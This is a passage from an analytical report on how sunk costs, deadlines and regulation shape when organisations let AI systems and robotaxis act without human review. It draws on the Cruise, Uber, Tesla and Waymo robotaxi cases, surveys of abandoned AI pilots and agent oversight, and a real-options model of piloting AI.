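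Some staff also earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said only a few people had them and that it had since ended them. It also acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers judge a car by how many miles it drives without help, its operator has a reason not to take over.

Business Insider's sources gave estimates of Uber's spending on the project that ranged from $600 million to $1 billion a year. The unit's leaders feared that Khosrowshahi might cancel it despite that spending. He had inherited the project and had no record of backing it, which should make it easier for a manager to stop. But a chief executive who is willing to cancel a project can still make it more dangerous if the people running it believe that a good demonstration will save their jobs. Directors in the unit risked losing jobs that paid around $1 million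 a year.

Uber stopped testing after the crash and restarted in December 2018 with two people in each car, emergency braking switched on and a top speed of 25 mph. It sold its self-driving unit two years later. By April 2025, it was offering rides in Waymo's cars through its app, according to *Uber CEO* (Jones, 2025).

### Cruise's race to expand

GM bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, for about $1 billion in 2016. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in the city in June 2022. Transport Topics' *GM's Cruise Pushes Past Glitches to Map Robotaxi Expansion* reported that Cruise hoped to expand rapidly and reach $1 billion in revenue by the end of 2025. William Riggs' *On GM & Cruise* recounts that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, spoke of up to $50 billion a year by 2030.

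Mathews (2024) interviewed 11 former Cruise employees and contractors for *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*. One said the goal for 2023 was $150 million in annual revenue. Revenue would then have had to multiply by about 2.6 each year to reach $1 billion in 2025, and more than double each year after that to reach $50 billion in 2030. The same person claimed that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, was basically deciding on deployments "on the fly at night".

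Former staff disagreed about whether the cars were ready. Some described cars that froze at junctions or failed to see objects close to the ground. Another said Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the 2022 launch and had at first cut the number of cars, or stopped them all, over small problems.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. It then pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side collision, and it was designed to pull over after a side collision instead of staying put. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't classify the lane as an acceptable place to stop.

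Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but an alert driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. Cruise had staff in Arizona who watched the cars remotely and helped them when they got stuck. By the time a three-second video of the crash reached their screens, the car had already begun to pull over. Remote assistance like this isn't human review of the car's immediate actions, because nobody can stop them in time.

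One terrible crash doesn't establish that Cruise removed its drivers too soon. Cruise said this was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. From that record, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one injury per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. That range is too wide to show whether Cruise's cars injured pedestrians more often than human drivers would have on the same streets.

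### What the law firm found

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, the same day Barra had stressed the company's expansion plans to analysts. The department said the cars were unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and filed the firm's report with another California regulator in January (Cruise, 2024).

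More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators and city officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives played, or tried to play, a full video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but it did not find that anyone had deliberately misled them. It had interviewed 88 people from Cruise and none of the regulators.

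The firm did not assess whether Cruise's cars were safe, so its report can't show that growth targets led to a premature launch. It does show that after the accident, Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early media reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision. When safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road, Vogt and the chief operating officer said the data did not justify it. Growth targets could have influenced that answer, but so could their belief that a human driver had caused the accident.

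### Why GM stopped

Cruise took all its cars off the road after losing its permit, and nearly all its senior managers left. The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024) puts Cruise's 2023 loss at $3.48 billion. For more than a year, GM kept saying it was committed to Cruise, but in December 2024 it announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business and use Cruise's engineers to develop driver assistance for its own cars.

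Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, reports that GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* draws on company filings to report more precisely that GM had invested $2.4 billion, while Cruise had made operating losses of more than $10 billion on revenue of less than $500 million.

GM (2024) said that expanding the business would take considerable time and resources. Barra added that running a robotaxi fleet was expensive and not GM's core business, and GM expected to save about $1 billion a year, according to Popular Science's *GM is killing Cruise robotaxis*. These are all future costs. Barra had also chaired Cruise's board and promoted the company for years, so the self-justification theory from the sunk-cost experiments would predict that she'd find it especially hard to give it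 up. GM may have waited a year too long, but a new management team deserved some time to show whether it could fix the business.

### Tesla's pay milestones

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Elon Musk, its chief executive, that could be worth about $1 trillion over ten years. He earns it in 12 parts, each of which requires Tesla to reach a target stock-market value and an operating milestone. The 12 operating milestones include a million robotaxis in commercial operation and 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, but none is about safety.

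The award can't explain why Tesla started its robotaxi service, which opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, about five months before shareholders voted on the award. At first, an employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car to monitor it. Tesla began offering some rides without this monitor in January 2026, two months after the vote. The timing fits the idea that the award encouraged Tesla to remove the monitors. But Musk had been promising driverless taxis since at least 2019, and he already owned enough Tesla shares to profit enormously if investors believed him.

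The subscription milestone gives Tesla less reason to remove human drivers, because it can sell subscriptions to software that still needs someone to watch the road. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, began investigating that software in about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the cars had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. Most of these cars belonged to private owners who were supposed to be supervising them, so the investigation is of little use for judging the robotaxis. Tesla reported robotaxi crashes to the regulator in 2025 but asked it to keep the descriptions confidential, which made it hard for outsiders to judge who was at fault.

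### Was Waymo really slower?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, removed the driver before Cruise did. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, 11 years after Google began the project, but was slower to expand than Cruise. In November 2022, California had only just allowed Waymo to carry passengers in San Francisco without a driver, while Cruise was planning to open in Phoenix and Austin by the end of the year (CBT News, *Robotaxi startups Waymo and Cruise press on while other AV companies fold*). Riggs, a professor who studies autonomous vehicles, contrasted Waymo with Cruise's "really aggressive scaling strategy".

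Waymo has published much better safety evidence than the other three. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. If those figures are roughly right, putting a person back behind the wheel could make the cars more dangerous.

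However, Waymo's own researchers did the study. They also had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, and the cars drove only in areas that Waymo had chosen and mapped. The distance is too short to learn much about deaths. American drivers are involved in about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same death rate would have about a 49% chance of recording none in 56.7 million miles. A fleet would have to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower.

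Injury statistics can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

### Comparing the four companies

| Company | Money spent | Deadline or incentive | Who could stop a release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | $600 million to $1 billion a year by 2018 | Demonstration for the new chief executive, service planned for December 2018, some milestone bonuses | Its own managers; Arizona had no safety approval process | Killed a pedestrian in 2018, went back to two operators, later sold the unit |
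| Cruise | Over $10 billion in operating losses | $150 million in revenue in 2023, $1 billion by 2025 | Its chief executive, a board that GM controlled, California's regulators | Lost its permit in 2023; GM ended funding in 2024 |
| Tesla | No separate figure published | Pay milestones for robotaxis and subscriptions | Its own managers in Texas at launch; regulators too in California | Began some rides without in-car monitors in January 2026 |
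| Waymo | Over $11 billion raised by late 2024 | A goal of one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 | Its own managers, California's regulators | Expanded to several cities with far fewer reported injuries than human drivers |

Sunk costs don't explain well why some companies moved faster than others. Cruise and Waymo each spent or raised more than $10 billion but expanded at different speeds, and Uber cut its operators only about two years after setting up its self-driving unit. It would be fairer to compare what each company had spent when it removed a person from its cars, but the companies don't publish that figure. Competition explains the difference at least as well, because Uber was trying to catch up with Waymo, which had less reason to hurry.

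The effects of regulation are easier to see because the same company often behaves differently in different states. Uber had to stop its tests in San Francisco after its cars ran red lights in 2016, while Arizona let it continue testing. Waymo could charge for rides in Arizona before it could in San Francisco. Tesla kept drivers at the wheel in its California ride service, where it lacked a driverless permit, but removed monitors from some cars in Austin. In each case the company had the same past spending and the same leaders in both places, so neither can explain the difference.

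But lax regulation doesn't force a company to be careless. Waymo tested in Arizona under the same rules as Uber. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and that Arizona officials had collected no safety information from any of the companies. Strict rules can also fail to prevent harm. California approved Cruise's driverless service and suspended it only after the October crash.

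A veto may matter most when its holder has no stake in the deadline. Vogt had a revenue goal to meet and also decided when to deploy cars. GM had enough seats on Cruise's board to overrule him but mostly let the company run itself. After Herzberg's death, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to explain how they would manage crashes and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts review each plan before testing began. Those experts could judge a plan without knowing whether the company was rushing because of a bonus, a rival or money it had already spent.

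Any pattern among four companies could easily be luck. If two of them released their cars too early, an unrelated factor present at just two of the companies would have a one in six chance of matching the early pair. With three such factors, the chance of at least one match would be 42%. Researchers could get a much larger sample by comparing launches city by city, with the error rate at each launch. That would help them measure the effect of regulation, but sunk costs would still be hard to isolate, because a company's total spending rises with every launch while its cars usually improve.

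## How often do organisations cancel AI projects or keep people in charge instead?

Organisations often give up on AI projects. In one large survey, they abandoned nearly half of their pilots, and in another, about half had delayed or scaled back AI agents when the costs began to outweigh the value. Most teams that run agents also limit what the agents can do before a person steps in. These findings are the best evidence against the idea that past commitments usually push organisations into premature autonomy. They are weaker evidence about the few systems that do act alone, because a company can cancel most of its AI projects and still give too much authority to one it keeps.

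### Abandoned pilots

The most quoted figure comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), which reports that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. S&P Global, which sells market research, including this series of surveys, surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in IT and other parts of the business in North America and Europe (S&P Global, 2025). They answered in October and November 2024, when few companies were using AI agents. *'AI fatigue' is settling in as companies' proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) gave 42% as the share for 2025 so far, which can make the figure seem more recent than it is.

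The survey's respondents reported what percentage of AI proofs of concept (small trials of an idea) their organisation abandons before production. Stopping a trial is usually cheap, and few people outside the team need to know about it. The answers are therefore weak evidence of whether managers can give up an expensive system that is already running, or bring back reviewers they have dismissed.

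The increase is also less dramatic than it looks. Respondents said their organisations abandoned 46% of pilots on average. If abandonment rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average of 46% means that 42% of companies abandoned more than half of their pilots, which matches the survey. With an average of 31%, 17% of companies would have done so. The average company may therefore have gone from dropping 31% of its pilots to dropping 46%, which is a large change but much less than a doubling.

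Companies were right to end some of those pilots. The blogger kcalhoon gives the example of Johnson & Johnson, which started 900 AI projects and later kept fewer than a tenth of them. When companies try many cheap ideas, a high abandonment rate can mean they are choosing well.

The survey also includes a small piece of evidence that executive mandates are not always carried out. An IT employee at a manufacturer told S&P Global that staff were "constantly pushing the brakes on any AI goals" from senior executives because they couldn't see benefits that justified the cost.

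A survey with a different sponsor and question can give almost the opposite result. Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, found that only 2.5% of organisations reported project failure or a negative return. According to National Technology News' *AI report finds most enterprise AI projects delivering value despite security concerns*, Jitterbit surveyed 1,500 IT decision-makers, 78% of whom said their AI projects had delivered moderate to high value. This survey and S&P Global's could both be accurate. A company that drops six of its ten pilots and is happy with the other four might tell S&P Global that it abandons most projects and tell Jitterbit that AI is a success.

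Gartner (2026), a technology research and advisory company, surveyed 1,303 people about scaling AI between January and April 2026. Their organisations all had at least $50 million in annual revenue, but only 22% had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. Many of the other 78% were probably still testing AI or using it in a single department, so they had not necessarily cancelled any projects.

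In the same survey, 85% of the leaders planned to spend more on AI in 2026. Raising spending when few organisations have succeeded looks a little like escalation, but a company that expected AI to keep improving would do the same. Gartner says "high performers" got positive returns from 81% of their AI projects. It defines these companies partly by their habit of discontinuing weak projects, which itself raises the percentage. If six out of ten projects pay off and a company drops three of the other four, its success rate rises from 60% to 86% without any project getting better.

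### Are companies giving up on AI agents?

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that organisations would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. This is a forecast, though people sometimes quote it as if it had already happened. Gartner published it alongside a poll in which it asked 3,412 webinar attendees how much their organisations had invested in agents, not whether they had cancelled any. Despite the cancellations it predicted, Gartner also expected agents to become much more autonomous, making at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own by 2028.

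Nobody has published a count that settles how often organisations cancel AI agent projects. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026) comes closest. It surveyed 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories in April and May 2026. KPMG, which sells AI consulting, asked whether their organisations had questioned, delayed or scaled back AI agents because the expected costs had begun to outweigh the value. About a quarter had scaled back and a similar share had delayed or paused, for a total of 49%. Another fifth had questioned the decision but changed nothing.

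This question comes close to testing for escalation of commitment, because it covers what people did after bad news about a project. About 70% of the organisations that reported doubts acted on them. Some of the rest may have reassessed the project and found it still worthwhile. However, KPMG did not ask how long organisations waited or how much they had already spent, and scaling back is a much smaller step than cancelling. The doubts were also about cost, and a company that finds its agents too expensive might run fewer of them, but it might equally cut spending on the people who check them. Nearly two-thirds of the organisations said they would consider incentives for staff to use AI more.

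Sinch (2026), which sells customer communications software, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries about AI agents that were already talking to customers. In the survey, 74% said their enterprise had rolled back or shut down such an agent because of a governance failure, and 62% said they had agents live. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 36% of the enterprises had withdrawn one agent and still had another running, so companies often keep using agents after a rollback.

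Nearly a third of these organisations cited exposure of customer data as the main cause, and 22% cited false answers or risk to the brand, according to Customer Experience Dive. These rollbacks count against the claim that companies can't give up a faulty system, but they also suggest that many companies deployed an agent to customers before it was ready.

Among organisations with mature guardrails, 81% had rolled back an agent. Their agents may have been no worse than other organisations' agents. Companies that monitor their agents closely will notice more faults, and some may have built their guardrails only after a failure. If better monitoring explains the high rate, a company that has never withdrawn an agent may not know how often its agents are wrong.

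### How much can agents do alone?

How much agents can do before a person steps in is a more direct measure of caution than cancellation rates. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. The survey received 306 responses, and the analysis concentrated on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Only 60 respondents answered the question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these, 68% said at most ten, and 47% said fewer than five.

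The interviews suggest that teams set these limits on purpose. Sixteen of the 20 had fixed the order of the agent's tasks in advance, and only one let its agent explore freely, in a test environment with automated checks on the results. An agent that investigated software failures could write reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. Teams often released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there mattered less and experts were nearby. Respondents put reliability well ahead of governance or legal compliance when Pan and colleagues asked about the biggest difficulty in developing agents.

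This is what we would expect if organisations matched authority to reliability, but the study has limits. Many respondents came through events at Berkeley and the researchers' contacts, and companies with embarrassing systems had little reason to take part. The widely quoted finding that 74% relied on people to evaluate their agents is based on only 31 answers. The number of steps is a crude measure of authority, since an agent can delete a database in one step or read a hundred documents without affecting anybody. The study ended in November 2025, so it covers agents that are now more than a year old.

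Surveys of managers around that time also found little interest in full autonomy. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 leaders responsible for business software at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees. Three-quarters were piloting or deploying some kind of AI agent, or had already deployed one. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that needed no human oversight.

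Large American companies seem to have become more careful as they used agents more. The share of leaders requiring a person to validate agents' outputs rose from 22% in the first quarter of 2025 to 63% a year later, according to KPMG (2026). CIO Dive reports that in the third quarter of 2025 over 60% of leaders were putting people in the loop because they didn't trust the agents, up from 45% in the previous quarter. The share of companies deploying agents grew from 33% to over 40% over the same period.

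These figures fluctuate a lot. In the next quarter, KPMG found that the share deploying agents had fallen from 42% to 26%, and said this did not reflect what it was seeing at leading companies. The third-quarter survey had only 130 respondents, but chance alone would not usually produce a 16-point drop. Probably the mix of respondents had changed, or they understood "deployment" differently. The rise from 22% to 63% is large enough that some of it is probably real, though its exact size is doubtful.

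A "human in the loop" may also only check an agent's outputs, without overseeing each action. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), 52% of 204 American leaders chose this approach, making it the most popular way to reduce the risks of agents. It counts as human review if the agent is drafting a report, but if the agent sends emails or changes customer records along the way, those actions take effect before anyone checks them. In the KPMG survey of 20 countries, only about a third of organisations said they were very clear about where people should review, correct or override AI.

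### Does autonomy follow reliability, experience or spending?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data on how people use agents rather than managers' reports. It analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and 998,481 actions that other companies' agents took using Anthropic's models. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Automated approval is now the default on several plans, so new users on those plans start with a different setting from the people studied.

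Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving every step to watching the agent work. That's plausible, but a user who is watching may stop the agent only after it has made a mistake, such as deleting a file.

The comparison can't show that experience made people more trusting. It covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published its results in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start, while more cautious people used it less or stopped. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to separate these explanations.

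The evidence is mixed on whether people give agents more autonomy because the agents have become more reliable. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which is consistent with people responding to better performance. But among users in general, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. If better models were the only cause, run length should have jumped each time Anthropic released a new one. Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also played a part.

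In Anthropic's study of companies' own agents, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. That is reassuring, though 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). If complex tasks go wrong more often, people are checking least where errors are most likely. This needn't be a mistake, because a complex task has more steps and so takes more work to check. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and couldn't see whether someone at the customer's company checked the work later. It also sells the agents, and it argues in the same study that people give them less autonomy than they can handle.

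The sunk-cost explanation requires evidence that people grant AI more authority because they have spent more, but neither Anthropic nor Pan and colleagues report how authority varied with spending. Someone with 750 sessions has usually paid more than someone with 50, so experience and sunk cost rise together. Anthropic could separate them by giving a random half of new subscribers a surprise refund, much as the researchers in Zambia did with water treatment. If the refunded subscribers approved actions one by one for longer than the others, money already spent would be part of the reason people grant more authority.

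S&P Global (2026) reports that companies that do better with AI tend to prefer applications with a person in the loop over immediate full autonomy. This suggests that a company can keep reviewers and still compete. It doesn't prove that keeping people involved improved the results, because careful companies may also choose better projects.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Companies that cut customer service staff for AI are a harder test of whether organisations will reverse course, because they had announced savings and had reputations to defend. Job cuts are less common than companies expect. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of respondents who said AI had reduced their workforce over the past year was about half the share who had predicted it a year earlier. More people are therefore available to review AI's work than the forecasts implied, but a company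 that had already booked the savings would still have to find the money elsewhere.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made one of the best-known claims about AI in customer service in February 2024, when it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna said this was two-thirds of its customer service chats and equalled the work of 700 full-time agents. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Klarna had stopped hiring, and its own workforce shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. The 700 figure was an estimate of work done, not the number of people dismissed, and many of Klarna's service agents worked for outside contractors.

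In May 2025, 15 months after the announcement, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna published no error rate, so it's hard to judge whether it had given the assistant authority too early or customers disliked talking to it.

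Klarna kept using the assistant after what newspapers described as a U-turn. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Siemiatkowski had promoted the assistant more loudly than almost any other chief executive, yet he admitted in public that Klarna had gone too far. His admission counts against self-justification as an explanation, although he could make it without giving up the savings.

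Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much faster. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, about a month after announcing the cuts, the bank apologised, said it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant, and let the staff keep them.

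The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls should have raised doubts. At ten minutes each, those calls would take about 333 hours, or the working week of about nine people. They would have had to average 51 minutes to justify cutting 45 jobs. There may have been other reasons for the cuts, but the bot's reported success could not justify them on its own. The bank did not have a large sum at stake in the 45 jobs, and its union could count the calls. The bank announced a partnership with OpenAI in the same month as the reversal, so it had not lost interest in AI.

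Salesforce, an American software company, made much larger cuts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in September 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling so many customer conversations. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of these people to other jobs. It sells the same kind of agent to other companies under the name Agentforce, so Benioff's account also served as advertising for its product.

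Three months later, The Information reported that Salesforce executives had become less confident in language models. One customer, the home security company Vivint, had told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after each conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't, for no clear reason. Salesforce helped Vivint add fixed rules that sent the survey every time. Salesforce was promoting this approach more widely, using ordinary software for steps that must happen the same way each time. It announced no plan to rebuild its support team, although some commentators took the news to mean that it regretted its job cuts.

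A company can use fixed rules to reduce an agent's authority instead of trusting it or hiring someone to check it. This is attractive to a company that has already cut its reviewers. But fixed rules only help with steps that someone can specify in advance, and the rules themselves can be wrong, as Robodebt's income averaging was.

All three companies kept using AI, and the two that brought people back did so within 15 months. Amazon likewise kept its coding agent after the Cost Explorer interruption but required peer review for access to live systems. These companies could correct themselves fairly cheaply because a new hire can learn customer service in weeks. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank also faced loud complaints from customers or staff. Companies may be slower to correct a system whose mistakes affect people with less power to object.

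### MD Anderson's $62 million adviser

An organisation can also spend heavily on an AI system without ever giving it any authority. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool that was to use IBM's Watson system to read patients' records and recommend treatments. Auditors from the University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, reported in 2016 that the project had cost more than $62 million. By then IBM had stopped supporting the tool, and doctors had never used it to treat patients outside pilot tests.

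The spending looks like escalation. MD Anderson's first contract with IBM was for $2.4 million, and the hospital extended it 12 times until IBM's fees reached about $39 million. Many of these extensions may have seemed reasonable at the time, since each cost little compared with the value of a working cancer adviser. But in 2016 the hospital moved to a new electronic patient record system, which the adviser couldn't read. Continuing would have meant paying to connect the two and testing the adviser again.

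The hospital spent tens of millions of dollars on Watson and publicised the project widely, yet it neither let Watson choose treatments nor put it into ordinary use with doctors checking its advice. This suggests that sunk costs don't lead directly to autonomy, although medicine has strong barriers to autonomy because doctors are personally responsible for treatment and can be sued. General Motors similarly closed Cruise's robotaxi business after more than $10 billion in operating losses. In both cases, past spending may have delayed the decision to stop but did not prevent it.

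The auditors examined contracts and payments but gave no opinion on whether the adviser worked, and IBM maintained that the hospital could have put it into use. The case is therefore evidence that escalation can happen without autonomy, but not that the hospital saved patients from a dangerous system.

### Which failures come to light?

We know about MD Anderson's project because a public university audited it. A private hospital could have dropped the same project without outsiders hearing of it. Robodebt, Horizon and MiDAS are well documented because they harmed thousands of people, who then went to court or to the press. Most of the evidence on premature autonomy comes from disasters like these, which can make the problem look more common than it is.

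Surveys of cancelled projects and public inquiries both miss AI systems that were given autonomy too early but did too little harm to be investigated. Suppose companies start 1,000 AI projects, cancel 450, run 500 with human review and let 50 act alone. In 20 of those 50, a reviewer would have been worth the cost, and two of the 20 do enough harm to cause a public inquiry. A researcher who reads the inquiries will find premature autonomy both times, while one who surveys cancellations will report that companies sensibly stopped 45% of their projects. Neither will find the other 18 systems, which are still running and making uncounted mistakes.

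Studying only failed projects also makes it hard to work out what caused the failures. Inquiries into these projects regularly find deadlines, savings targets and large sums already spent. But if 80% of failed projects had a savings target and 80% of successful ones did too, the targets wouldn't explain why some projects failed, and nobody could discover this by looking only at failures. The surveys don't help, because they don't record whether the abandoned projects had savings targets, long contracts or an executive's backing.

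Surveys also count projects instead of money. Imagine a company with 100 pilots that cost $100,000 each and one faulty system that cost $20 million. If it cancels 46 pilots and keeps the faulty system, it has cancelled 46% of its pilots, but these account for only about 15% of its spending. Sunk costs should matter most for the $20 million system, yet keeping or cancelling it barely changes the percentage of projects cancelled. A better study would start with a list of every system that a group of organisations approved, whatever happened to it later. It would record what each had cost and how often it was wrong, and check every few months whether a person still reviewed its decisions.

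## When is early commitment justified, and what keeps authority tied to reliability?

Committing early to an AI system can be justified if the company learns a lot from using it, can upgrade it cheaply or would lose business by waiting. In all three cases, people can keep checking the system's output after the company buys it, so early commitment doesn't require removing human review early. Research on failing projects suggests that people are more willing to stop if someone else has set the limit in advance, though much of the evidence comes from experiments with imaginary projects. US federal agencies now have to test their riskiest AI systems and stop using those that fail, but outsiders have little evidence of how well the agencies comply.

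### The case for committing early

A company that uses AI learns things it can't learn by watching other companies. A retailer that uses an agent for refunds finds out which cases the agent handles badly, which customer records are wrong and which employees are good at spotting the agent's mistakes. Competition can make starting early more urgent, since the first company to offer a better service may win customers who don't return to its rivals.

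Rapid progress in AI is a reason both to commit early and to wait. An agent that makes too many mistakes today may be reliable in a year, and a company that has already prepared its data and trained its staff could benefit immediately. But a company that builds its procedures around today's model may have to redo much of that work for the next one.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, turns these considerations into a real-options model, a mathematical model that puts a value on being able to decide later, when more is known. Tewari is a venture investor at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and may own investments that the argument affects. AI investors have an interest in companies buying quickly, yet in the model a small trial is often the better choice.

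### Deploy, pilot or wait

In Tewari's model, a company can deploy AI now, wait, or run a pilot. If it deploys, it pays the full cost and starts earning immediately, but its system benefits from only part of any later progress in AI. If it waits, it spends nothing and deploys later only if that would be profitable. A pilot costs a little and earns nothing at first, but the company learns to use AI better before it makes the same decision later.

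| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m₀ | Present frontier, or how useful the best available AI is now | 10 |
| M | Future frontier | 10 or 30, with equal odds |
| μ | Average future frontier | 20 |
| k₀ | The company's own capability, such as good data and trained staff | 1 |
| A | How much the task is worth to the company | 1 |
| I | Cost of full deployment, which the company can't recover | 22 |
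| ρ | Share of later progress that a system deployed now captures | 20% |
| d | Capability gained from full deployment | 0 |
| ℓ | Capability gained from a pilot | 0.3 |
| p | Cost of a pilot | 2 |
| δ | Present value of one unit of money received later | 1 (no discounting) |

Running a system for one period earns A × capability × frontier. The three choices are therefore worth:

Deploy = A k₀ m₀ − I + δ A (k₀ + d) [m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]

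Wait = δ × average of max(A k₀ M − I, 0)

Pilot = −p + δ × average of max(A (k₀ + ℓ) M − I, 0)

The "max" means that the company deploys later only if it expects a profit, and otherwise gets zero.

If the company in the example deploys now, it pays 22 and earns 10 in the first period. The frontier will rise by 10 on average, but the system captures only 20% of that, so it earns an average of 12 in the second period. The total is 10 − 22 + 12 = 0.

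If the company waits, it deploys if the frontier reaches 30, making 30 − 22 = 8, and does nothing if the frontier stays at 10, so waiting is worth 4 on average. A pilot raises the company's capability to 1.3, so at a frontier of 30 it would earn 39 and make 17 after paying 22 for deployment. At a frontier of 10 it would earn only 13, so it would stop after the pilot. The pilot is therefore worth 8.5 on average before its cost of 2, and 6.5 after it.

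The pilot is the best choice here. Deploying now is worth 10ρ − 2, so it beats the pilot only if the system captures more than 85% of later progress. A company might manage that if it can swap in a new model without rebuilding everything around it.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most.

| Change to the example | Deploy now | Wait | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 6.5 |
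| The future frontier is certain to be 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The future frontier is 15 or 35 | 1 | 6.5 | 9.75 |
| Full deployment also raises capability to 1.3 | 3.6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Delay costs the company 7 in lost business | 0 | −3 | −0.5 |
| The company always deploys after a pilot | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Uncertainty makes both waiting and piloting more valuable, because the company can back out if AI improves less than it hoped. Faster progress makes every choice more valuable but helps immediate deployment least, because the deployed system gains so little from it. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox".

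The case for committing early is stronger if the company learns by using the system. If full deployment taught the company as much as a pilot does, deploying now would be the best choice once the system captured about 42% of later progress, instead of 85%. Competition can also justify committing early, but in this example only if a delay would cost the company more than 6.5.

The last row departs from Tewari's model, which assumes that the company will stop if the future frontier disappoints. A company that deploys anyway pays 22 to earn 13 when the frontier stays at 10. This loss of 9 makes the pilot worth less than waiting. If the chance of deploying anyway is more than 56%, the company would do better not to run the pilot. Starting small is therefore a safe way to commit only if the company can stop after a disappointing result.

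### What the model leaves out

Tewari's model has no term for harm from errors, and it doesn't treat a system's authority as a choice. Suppose the company could capture all later progress, which would make immediate deployment worth 8, compared with 6.5 for the pilot. If errors by today's models would cost customers 2, immediate deployment would be worth only 6 to the company and its customers together. The company would still choose it if it didn't have to compensate customers.

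But the company could also deploy the system and keep its reviewers. If review cost 0.5 and prevented three-quarters of the harm, deployment would be worth 8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 7, more than the pilot. Early deployment is therefore justified in this case only with human review. An argument for adopting AI quickly is not enough to justify letting it act alone.

Keeping the reviewers may even help the company learn faster, because their corrections show which cases the agent gets wrong.

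The model also simplifies by assuming that the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot, and that an easily upgraded system costs no more to build. Its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates from real companies, as Tewari acknowledges, so the 85% threshold should not guide an actual purchase.

### Do limits set in advance work?

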